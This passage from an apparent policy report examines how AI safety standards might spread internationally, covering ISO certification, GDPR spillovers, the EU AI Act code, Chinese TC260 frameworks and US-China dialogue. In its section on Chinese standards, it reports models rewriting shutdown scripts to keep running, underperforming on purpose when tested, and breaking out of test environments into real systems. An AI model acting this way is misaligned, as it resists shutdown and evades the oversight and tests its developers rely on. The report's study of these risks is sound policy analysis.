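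The reward for certification may also be limited. *The ISO 14001 Environmental Standard and Exports* (Blyde, 2025) finds that certification made firms in Ecuador more likely to start exporting but did not increase how much they exported or how fast their exports grew. A certificate seems to help most when foreign buyers know little about a firm. By that logic, an unknown laboratory in Seoul or Abu Dhabi has more to gain from an AI safety certificate than DeepSeek, whose models foreign customers already use.

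### Certificates without the practice

A firm can hold an ISO 14001 certificate without showing that it pollutes less. The standard requires a commitment to improve and a system for doing so, and an auditor checks the system.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash) found that, among about 3,700 American facilities, those that joined the standard improved their compliance with government regulations. But American regulators could inspect and fine those facilities whether or not they joined. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014), a later comparison of countries, found that the standard's effectiveness depended on how strict each country's own rules were.

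Buyers can supply some of the missing pressure. In a survey published in 2006, Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor studied Chinese firms certified to ISO 9000, a related standard for quality management. Some firms chose to use the standard in their daily work, while others did little more than satisfy the auditor, and much depended on whether customers monitored them and would punish a failure. A foreign company that asks an AI developer for a certificate but never follows up is likely to see little improvement in the developer's safety practice.

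### What European privacy law changed elsewhere

Privacy law is a closer comparison with AI because it also concerns software that companies can distribute worldwide at little cost. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers websites based in the EU and websites elsewhere that serve people in the EU. It does not cover, for example, an Australian website with Australian readers, so any change it caused on that site would be a spillover.

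Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. They counted how many outside companies' servers each site contacted, since sites often pass on visitors' data this way. They also counted how many of those servers responded with cookies, small files that can identify a returning visitor. The table shows the immediate changes.

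| Website's owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | All outside servers | Servers that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside | Outside | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Websites beyond the law's reach therefore changed too, by a little under a third as much as websites it fully covered. The change was visible in June 2018 but soon faded. By November, these websites were contacting more outside servers than they had before the law. Their use of cookies returned to its earlier level by October, then fell again at about the time that Apple and Firefox released browsers that blocked many cookies.

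Studies of privacy policies disagree about how far the GDPR spread. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) found in *Filling the Void* that 75% of the firms in their sample used the same policy on their American and European websites. Frankenreiter tracked the policies of 693 websites from late 2017 to October 2019 and found that most American services gave Europeans more protection than Americans. Only a small minority applied GDPR-compliant policies worldwide. Google and Facebook, the usual examples of the Brussels effect, were outliers, according to a ProMarket summary of his study.

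The samples differ, but the findings may be compatible, because a company can post one document everywhere and include a paragraph that gives certain rights only to Europeans. Similarly, an AI developer's single global safety framework is weak evidence that it follows the same practices everywhere. An outsider has to check whether any of the framework's promises apply only in some countries.

The studies also disagree about why firms extend a rule. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis attribute the spillovers to the cost of following different standards in different parts of a firm. Frankenreiter doubts that this cost mattered much and suggests that some companies wanted good publicity or a reputation for privacy. The reason affects how long a practice lasts. A firm that wants to save money will split its product once that becomes cheap, but a firm that markets itself as careful has a reason to keep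 the stricter version.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found more spillover among firms with a physical presence in the EU, and suggest that compliance staff carry norms and resources across borders within their firms. If so, a Chinese developer that opens an office in Paris and hires a safety team there may change its practices more than one that sells to Europe from Hangzhou.

### What Europe requires of AI developers

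The EU's AI Act sets two levels of requirements for general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks including cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

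The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code's chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. They commit to writing a safety framework, testing for severe risks, deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, protecting model weights, and reporting to the EU's AI Office on each model and on serious incidents.

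The Code also requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and independently checking that this management works. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories have to say who holds each responsibility, which could have prevented some of the ambiguity about ByteDance's new safety department.

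These requirements differ in how easily a developer can confine them to Europe. The results of testing whether a model can help with a biological attack apply in every market, and securing the weights protects them from thieves everywhere. An internal safety team can't easily work only for European users. But a developer can limit content labels, user notices and some filters to Europe, and can send an incident report to Brussels without telling anyone else. If the theory holds, the Code's provisions on testing, weight security and staffing should spread furthest.

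### Who signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list later grew to 28 names, then shrank to 21 as eight small organisations, including Lawise and Humane Technology, disappeared and one was added. All the large developers stayed, so the fall in signatures is weak evidence about safety practice.

The non-European signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax have not signed, nor have Naver and G42, which have both published frameworks.

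| Developer | Position on the Code | Practice by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Signed all of it | Published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter | Published a fuller framework, but no evidence of a meaningful safety team |
| Mistral | Signed all of it | Had still not published a full framework |
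| Meta | Refused | Published a fuller framework as legal deadlines approached |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek | Absent | No published framework |

Whether a developer signed the Code does not show how careful it is. Meta refused to sign but published a fuller framework, while Mistral signed and did not publish one. The AI Act may explain Meta's behaviour better than the Code, because it applies to companies whether or not they sign. California's law was also approaching, so the table cannot show how much of the change was due to European rules.

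There is little evidence that signatories changed their practices worldwide. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined how its safety work matched the Code. Such an outline can include practices that OpenAI adopted years earlier, such as its Preparedness work. To show that the Code changed OpenAI's practices worldwide, an observer would need to find a practice that OpenAI started after July 2025 and also applies to models or users outside Europe.

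Developers sometimes launch a model in the United States weeks before Europe. Dated test reports would then be enough to show whether a developer finished the tests that the Code requires before the American launch, so that American users benefit too, or only before the European launch, as part of a regional process.

The Code can also reach developers without trade, through the template framework that METR based mainly on it. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the Brussels effect with a more cooperative process in which countries treat the AI Act as one approach among several and learn from one another. METR's template fits the cooperative process better, since a laboratory in Seoul could use it without having any European customers.

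Europe's wider influence on AI has been weaker than some researchers predicted. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply parts of the AI Act worldwide, especially its rules for high-risk products such as medical devices. The EU has since postponed some of those rules to December 2027 and others to August 2028, so nobody can test that prediction yet. The two researchers also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, but CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found few that did.

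### Why Chinese developers stayed away

*欧盟的“有条件需要”* (张颖, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, examines a different European code, on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026, including Meta, which had refused the stricter code for general-purpose models. No major Chinese model developer signed, and the only Chinese company 张颖 identified on the list was the computer maker Lenovo.

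张 suggests that Chinese developers who stay away may face case-by-case examination by European regulators, while those who sign and promote their open weights in Europe may prompt Beijing to restrict exports of their best models. China's draft rules of October 2026 make export restrictions less of a worry than they seemed in August, because open-source releases would receive near-automatic licences. Developers may also be staying away simply because Europe doesn't yet earn them enough to justify the cost.

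MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, up from well under half in 2023, according to its share prospectus. Z.ai still earned most of its revenue at home at that time. MiniMax's foreign revenue isn't necessarily European, and much of it came from consumer apps, whose users rarely ask for safety documents. Even so, MiniMax has more to lose from a foreign rule than a laboratory that sells only in China, so it is a better first target for spreading a standard through trade.

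European demand for Chinese models is growing too. 张 reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by switching to a DeepSeek model, and that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software. European firms also became warier of depending on American suppliers after the US government's order against Anthropic in June. This demand gives Europe more influence over Chinese developers only if European customers would give up the savings when a developer failed to meet a safety condition.

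### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the nearest AI equivalent of ISO 14001. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. An outside auditor can then issue a certificate. Amazon's cloud business received one in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025.

The standard has advantages for developers in China, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf because it belongs to no single government and companies there already know this kind of certificate. Around 2000, Japan had 5,556 facilities certified under ISO 14001, compared with 1,042 in the United States. An Asian developer can also hire a local auditor, which avoids much of the political difficulty of inviting an American or British institute to test its models.

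A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. It does not certify that a particular model refuses to help with a cyber attack, and the standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities. A developer also chooses which parts of its business the auditor examines. If a company's cloud division holds the certificate, the laboratory that trains its open-weight models may not be covered.

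A buyer should ask to see the scope of a developer's management system certificate and check whether it includes the team that decides when to release a model. The certificate alone cannot show whether the management system affects decisions, so the buyer could also ask for one example of a release that the team delayed or changed because of a risk assessment.

### Buyers and cloud platforms

A large buyer can set more precise requirements than a general standard does. Siemens, for example, works directly with Alibaba Cloud, so it could write conditions into their contract. It might ask for test results on the exact version of Qwen it will use, prompt notice of serious incidents, and permission for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governments can include the same conditions when they buy AI services. Alibaba would have a commercial reason to comply, but if it refused, it would lose only the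 contract.

Alibaba might still apply the conditions only to Siemens. To encourage wider adoption, a buyer should ask for measures that are hard to limit to one customer, such as a biological misuse test on the base model before its release. Several buyers could also ask for the same test, which would save the developer from answering a different questionnaire each time.

Cloud platforms have influence because they bring many buyers together. When Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its Azure catalogue in January 2025, it said it had first put the model through automated safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. This gave Microsoft's customers some protection but required nothing of DeepSeek, because the weights were already public and Microsoft could host them without DeepSeek's help.

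A platform that wanted to change the developer's practice would need to offer more than hosting. It could give launch-day promotion, or a prominent place in its catalogue, to developers that send test results and allow outside testing before they publish the weights. The offer would appeal most to newer laboratories. A company whose model is already popular can expect platforms to host it anyway, because their customers will ask for it.

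Chinese buyers and standards could influence foreign developers in the same way. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that Chinese rules would spread through foreign companies, because many of them already make separate products for China. They thought Chinese exports were a more likely route. If Chinese developers start showing foreign customers certificates from the testing institute CAICT, their competitors in Europe and Korea may have to explain why they have nothing similar.

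### How developers avoid a standard

The privacy studies show that regional versions of websites are common, and AI services can also divide users by location. A developer might run stricter filters for users in France than for users in Kenya, even with the same underlying model. Outsiders can look for this by sending identical requests from several countries. Language and local law would explain some differences in the responses, but not a difference in how readily the model helps with malware.

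Other developers leave the market. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in 2024, gave no rights to companies or individuals based in the EU. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. A developer that withdraws loses those customers but keeps its old practice, so the regulator at most protects its own market and doesn't change what the developer does elsewhere.

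Withdrawing an open-weight model does not remove it from the market. Someone in Madrid can download a copy from another site, whose host may never have dealt with the developer. Trade spreads standards only when sellers want to keep their customers, and a download needn't involve a sale. A laboratory that publishes weights for prestige, to attract engineers or to support its cloud business may not care whether a European user has permission to use the model.

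European law covers free releases. According to 张, open-source developers are exempt from some documentation duties but still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, and the exemption doesn't apply to the most advanced models. The law is hard to enforce against a company with no office, staff or bank account in Europe. Regulators have more influence over the European businesses that build products on the weights, but those businesses can't repeat the developer's training or test a model before its release.

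Weak enforcement reduces the effect even on companies that do sell in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism within the EU of the pace and funding of the Commission's work on the AI Act. A foreign developer that expects nobody to check its safety reports has little reason to change its practice in Europe, and even less to do so elsewhere.

### Whether market conditions are coercion

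*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The charge has some substance. Signatories expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, so a company that refuses may face tougher treatment. The fines can also far exceed the benefit of selling in Europe for a short time. The Act allows penalties of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company with 5% of its sales in Europe, the maximum fine would equal 60% of a year's European sales.

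*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) raises a different objection. It argues that companies follow European rules to manage costs and the risk of exclusion, and that their compliance does not make the rules legitimate. Americans and Indians who use a model shaped by European law had no vote on that law.

Defenders can answer that the Code is optional. A company may prove compliance with the Act by other means, as xAI must for transparency and copyright, and Meta's refusal shows that a large American developer can decline to sign. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) presents signing as a way to get simpler and more predictable enforcement. European developers such as Mistral face the same rules. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argues that good regulation also builds the trust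 that innovation depends on.

On the definition used here, the AI Act's requirements for models sold in Europe are non-coercive, because the fines punish companies that sell there and break the rules, not those that stay out. The Code is harder to judge. The Commission is making an offer if it gives signatories a simpler process and treats everyone else as the Act already requires, but it is making a threat if it investigates companies more harshly because they refused to sign. It could answer the American charge by publishing how often it investigates signatories and non-signatories, and why.

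The objection about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, but it applies to every channel of foreign influence and to the developers themselves. People in India didn't vote on the safety policies of laboratories in San Francisco or Hangzhou either. European regulators could reduce the problem by inviting foreign developers and scientists to help revise the Code, and by focusing its worldwide influence on dangers that cross borders, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. Applying rules about copyright or acceptable speech to people outside Europe is harder to justify.

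## Scientific exchange and expert dialogue

Scientists have no market access or certification to offer foreign developers, so they can influence those developers only by changing what people in the developers' country consider dangerous, and only if someone there turns that view into a rule that engineers follow. China is the best-documented case. Between 2023 and 2026, Chinese standards documents began to include warnings about catastrophic AI risk that had been raised at international conferences, but few of these warnings have become requirements for developers.

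### From a conversation to a company rule

Expert dialogue usually begins to influence safety practice when scientists from several countries agree that something is dangerous, as nuclear scientists did at the 1963 Pugwash discussions. Respected people in one of those countries then repeat the warning at home, in terms that fit local concerns. An institution takes up the subject, so the work continues when the original scientists are busy or out of favour. Finally, a standards body or a company writes a rule, such as a requirement to test whether operators can always shut an AI agent down.

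The domestic restatement matters because officials rarely take policy from a foreign declaration. Singer and colleagues explain that academics in China are often the main channel for policy ideas, and some advise senior leaders directly. One of the most outspoken is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves. President Xi has praised Yao in a public letter, so a minister may listen to this warning from him even after ignoring it from a non-profit in San Francisco.

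Progress from scientists' statements to institutions and then to rules tends to stall at the later steps, which require more. Signing a statement takes a scientist a few days, but an institution needs staff and money, and a rule may delay a company's next release. In China, the institution started without staff, and the standards body that took up the warnings wrote only non-binding advice.

### How the concern grew in China

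Foreign scientists did not introduce to China the idea that people might lose control of AI. In 2021, two years before the summit at Bletchley Park, an advisory body to China's science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xue Lan, another Tsinghua professor, chaired the advisory body.

Foreign contact added status, regular meetings with peers and an institution to copy. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023, a month before the Bletchley summit. Its founders were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Participants at the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024, proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Further meetings followed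 in Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). In London in April 2026, the participants warned that people with limited technical skill might be able to use some state-level cyber attack methods within a year. They also called on governments to cooperate against biological misuse.

At the Bletchley summit, the Chinese government signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes there, and some Chinese experts began to want one too. Several said so on a panel in Beijing in June 2024, after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal to build a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed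 to become the national institute, and some websites were already presented as the institute's.

This looks like emulation at least as much as learning. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, think the government backed the project mainly to take part in global discussions. The scientists involved, though, appeared to be worried about the risks.

### What became of CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. It brought together existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the testing institute CAICT, so the government did not have to choose among them. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's AI safety institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

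CnAISDA's launch document calls for scientific consensus on risks and red lines. As a next step, the English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems. The difference may be a translator's choice, but it matters because developers can use a threshold to decide when to act.

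At home, the association hosted a session on safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025 with four Turing Award winners, including Yao and Bengio. ITHome reported that CAICT released the restated Chinese industry pledge at the session and said it would follow up with disclosure and testing.

Another body has since taken over at least part of CnAISDA's diplomatic role. In September 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new China-led world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as the country's main body for safety governance. The signing ceremony for the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization took place in July 2026, according to a weekly bulletin from a Chinese industrial-security research centre. There is no public sign that CnAISDA has gained its own staff or budget. Its members still matter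 because they include some of China's main testers of AI models. A foreign scientist with a test to share would probably do better to approach the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT directly, because they have engineers who could run it.

### Following the ideas into Chinese standards

The clearest official record of these ideas is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) on 9 September 2024, a second version on 15 September 2025, and *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026.

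Loss of control became steadily more prominent. In the first version, it appeared as an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness. In the second, the committee made preventing it a governing principle and suggested "circuit breakers" for emergencies. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, explained the change to Chinese readers in a commentary on the regulator's website. The commentary, an example of domestic restatement, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance (China Daily quotes the phrase).

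By version 3.0 the committee was describing particular behaviour, whereas years of joint declarations had produced much vaguer language. It reports that some models have rewritten shutdown scripts to keep working, and that others have performed badly on purpose after recognising a test. It also describes models that broke out of test environments and into real systems to improve their scores, which closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The preface warns that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. TC260 credits the shutdown and test-evasion cases to unnamed "industry reports", but foreign researchers had published similar findings. If the July break-in is one of the cases the committee had in mind, the evidence took about two months to get from an American company's disclosure into a Chinese standards document.

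The general wording on human control has a different history. The table traces that wording through Chinese texts cited by Singer and colleagues, by Sheehan and Singer, and in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of official Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American non-profit.

| Date | Text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Science ministry's ethical norms | AI is "always under human control" |
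| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Humans "retain the final decision-making authority" |
| July 2026 | Speech by President Xi | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to "forestall loss of control" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | The same list as Xi's, followed by the 2021 phrase about human control |

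TC260 therefore took its principle on loss of control almost directly from President Xi's speech, and his list came largely from a Politburo meeting the year before. Any foreign influence on these lines came earlier, through the experts who advise the leadership. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's members may have shaped the leaders' thinking by 2025, but no adviser has described how. The passages about shutdown scripts and escapes are better evidence of foreign influence, because their details come from research and incidents that developers and scientists had made public.

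Version 1.0 already warned that AI could help criminals obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and proposed that developers exclude sensitive material on these weapons from training data. Version 2.0 kept that remedy and added a warning that extremists could use a model that retrieves outside documents, so filtering training data alone would not be enough. On 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 appeared, AI Safety in China reported that the regulator had flagged the combination of AI and biology alongside loss of control. The scientists in London had raised biological misuse in April, but so had many others, so the timing is weak evidence of the scientists' influence.

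Red lines have made the least progress in official texts. In its governing principles, TC260 proposes research into shared norms for catastrophic risks and tells developers to hold a safety "bottom line", but it does not specify what result should make them stop. The framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets more specific red lines, but it is also voluntary.

### Whether developers have to comply

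The TC260 frameworks do not legally bind Chinese developers. Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, said that version 3.0 "is not mandatory" but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee products (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)). A company that expects an inspection therefore has some reason to read it.

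Parts of a framework can become binding quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, which helps explain the speed. The committee can turn advice into obligations, and did so first where the government already wanted control.

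Chinese policy on severe risks has moved more slowly. In late 2025, AI Safety in China found that TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention these risks only briefly, and that a new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements. CAICT ranked loss of control low that year because its method weighs the severity of an outcome against its near-term likelihood. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT judged the harm very high but the near-term likelihood low. The incidents of 2026 have presumably changed its estimate of the likelihood.

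In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), officials now describe a stricter system, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official from the internet regulator's technical centre, admitted that China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, says that in November officials were preparing wider standards and legislation, but gives no date for them. Until those standards and laws exist, a developer can ignore the passages on shutdown and deception without breaking a rule.

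### Whether both sides mean the same thing by safety

Sceptics think Chinese statements about AI safety serve other ends. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for political stability as well as for accidents. Version 3.0 gives the sceptics some support. Its list of risks includes models that produce illegal information, and "individual countries" that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips. This criticism of American policy comes a few pages after a discussion of rogue agents that American readers might welcome.

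Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues for coercion in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He says Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on safety, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls can change its position. Some evidence suggests this could backfire. A former American official told ChinaTalk in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China first gave the Biden administration's safety proposals a "cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about export controls. But China later agreed to talk while the controls remained, and the official could not say "whether we wore them down or won them over".

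The best reply to the sceptics is that a government that wanted only to impress foreigners would have released the frameworks at the United Nations. Sheehan and Singer note that version 2.0 came out at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the UN meetings, where China promoted a different initiative, and that the previous version had already led to domestic standards. The frameworks' content also counts against a purely political reading. Censorship doesn't require studying whether a model underperforms on purpose, and a Chinese agent that escapes its developer's control is most likely to do its first damage in China.

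Chinese officials can also reject an American proposal while sharing the concern behind it. On 14 September 2026, the day TC260 released version 3.0, a foreign ministry spokesman attacked Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development. Amodei had described the AI race as one between democratic and authoritarian governments. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) interprets the rebuke as a demand for an equal say in setting standards. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) points out that Trump also opposed restraint, so rejecting a slowdown hardly singles China out as insincere.

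Sceptics are right that most of China's binding rules protect the state's control of information, but their case is weaker when they dismiss all Chinese work on AI safety as a pretence. Foreign scientists can avoid much of the argument over the word *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", by discussing specific behaviours. Two laboratories that disagree about the word can still agree on how to check whether an agent edits the script meant to stop it.

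### The International AI Safety Report as common ground

Scientists need to agree on the facts before they can have that kind of conversation. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads, was set up after Bletchley for this purpose. It reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong, and leaves policy to governments. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations worked on the 2026 edition (Liu and Yuan, 2026, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*).

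Chinese experts helped to write and oversee the report's first edition in 2025. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. A Chinese official who reads about a risk in the report therefore has more to rely on than an American company's word. Liu and Yuan, who work at a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, summarised the report for the centre's readers, which is a small example of it reaching a Chinese policy audience.

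A summary does not by itself change a release decision, and no developer is known to have altered a model because of the report. More realistically, the report can save time. Testers in Seoul and Shanghai can start from the same account of what evaluations have found and spend a meeting on the points they dispute. But an annual review goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition appeared in February, five months before the break-in that made escaping agents a political subject.

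### The official dialogue between the United States and China

Governments control some things that scientists can't, including visas, export licences and access to incident reports. American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Direct talks on safety then stopped for two years, until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new intergovernmental dialogue (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

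The first session took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that economic officials meeting in New York had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. The two governments then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November. Their published texts, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the White House text has "super intelligence" where the Chinese government's has "AI".

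Neither government agreed to slow development, and the published terms don't require any developer to test, report or change anything. The presidents' November meeting added little on this point. Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The incident channel could still affect developers. Suppose an agent built in Hangzhou gets into a hospital's computers in Ohio. Chinese officials could use the channel to explain that nobody ordered an attack, but only the developer would know which version was running, what it had been told to do and whether copies were still active. The governments would therefore have to agree on what counts as an incident and tell companies what to record. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that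 the two sides need a habit of talking before an emergency. Rehearsing with a harmless, invented incident would build that habit and quickly show what information developers had failed to record.

In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) says the two countries should also create direct channels for companies and researchers. These would reach developers sooner than a line between ministries. Both governments could help by using their official dialogue to state publicly which exchanges they welcome, since small groups often avoid contact that the law allows.

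### What makes an exchange useful

People who keep meeting can have franker conversations than delegations that change with each government. All four founders of IDAIS were in London in April 2026, two and a half years after they started the dialogues. Official contacts have been less stable. The founding director of the American AI safety institute resigned soon after the change of president in 2025. The United States had promised $11 million to the international network of institutes, but $3.8 million of it was to come through an aid agency that the new administration largely dismantled. A funder who wants lasting contact should pay for the same ten or twelve people to meet for several years, including some junior engineers who will still be working on models when the professors retire.

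The meetings should also produce a shared test that engineers can use, because a joint statement against loss of control contains nothing specific for developers to do. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red teaming, which shows that a third country can host technical work with an institute on the American Entity List. The shutdown problem in Framework 3.0 would be a good next subject, because the Chinese standards committee has described it and foreign laboratories have studied it. The participants could write a test, publish it in Chinese and English, and have one laboratory in each country run it on a domestic model.

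Someone then has to take the result to developers in their own country. Concordia AI has done this more visibly than CnAISDA. One of its staff helped to write the first *International AI Safety Report*, and the consultancy later wrote frameworks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.ai and tested a model for DeepSeek. These links don't prove that the international work caused the later projects, but they put people who knew the foreign research in direct contact with Chinese developers. Another route is through TC260, which has set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page study of agents that sets out 11 threats and a response to each (AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). A Chinese laboratory that had run the shutdown test could submit it to that group as a draft standard, along with its own results. The organisers should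 therefore budget for a local engineer to spend the following year on the draft, which may cost less than another conference.

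## Sharing complex safety technology between rival laboratories

Engineers in another country can run a shutdown test from a document, without help from the people who designed it. Other safety methods depend on the system around them and on know-how that their makers never wrote down. A developer abroad may need months of direct help to use one of these methods, and the only people able to give it may work for a rival. AI laboratories have little experience of giving rivals this kind of help. American nuclear weapons laboratories have more, because they had reason to want Soviet, Chinese, Pakistani and Russian weapons to be safe too.

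### Seat belts and automatic brakes

An accidental nuclear explosion could start a war if the country where it happened mistook it for an attack. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought every nuclear state should therefore get help with preventing unauthorised use: "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this." The United States helped Britain, France, the Soviet Union and later Russia, but withheld important methods from China and Pakistan.

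States have shared nuclear safety technology with rivals in some cases but not others. Researchers had mostly explained this by the drawbacks for the sender. Help can look like approval of nuclear weapons, encourage the recipient to take more risks, or cause political trouble at home. As Ding argued in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the technology itself also matters, because some devices are much harder to share than others.

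Ding compares seat belts with automatic emergency braking. An engineer who has seen a seat belt understands it and can fit one to almost any car. Automatic braking has to work with a particular car's sensors, brakes and software. Anyone helping a rival carmaker install it would have to learn how the rival's car works, and would probably reveal something about their own.

The early permissive action link was a lock that disabled a nuclear weapon until someone entered the right code. Another country could take the idea and design its own version. Designers built later locks and safety devices into the weapon itself, so engineers who want to pass one on need to share tacit knowledge without giving away weapon secrets. They learn how to do that by working together on less sensitive problems, which also shows each side whether the other respects the limits.

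Ding's theory predicts that enemies can share a simple device with little prior contact, but can share a complex one only after substantial technical cooperation. The sender needs a motive either way. Ding tested the theory on four American cases, using archives and 20 interviews.

| Recipient | What the United States could share | Earlier contact between engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | The idea of a coded lock | Little | Shared |
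| China, 1990–1999 | Advanced locks and other complex devices | Growing, but narrow and closely supervised | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Advanced locks and other complex devices | Very little | Withheld |
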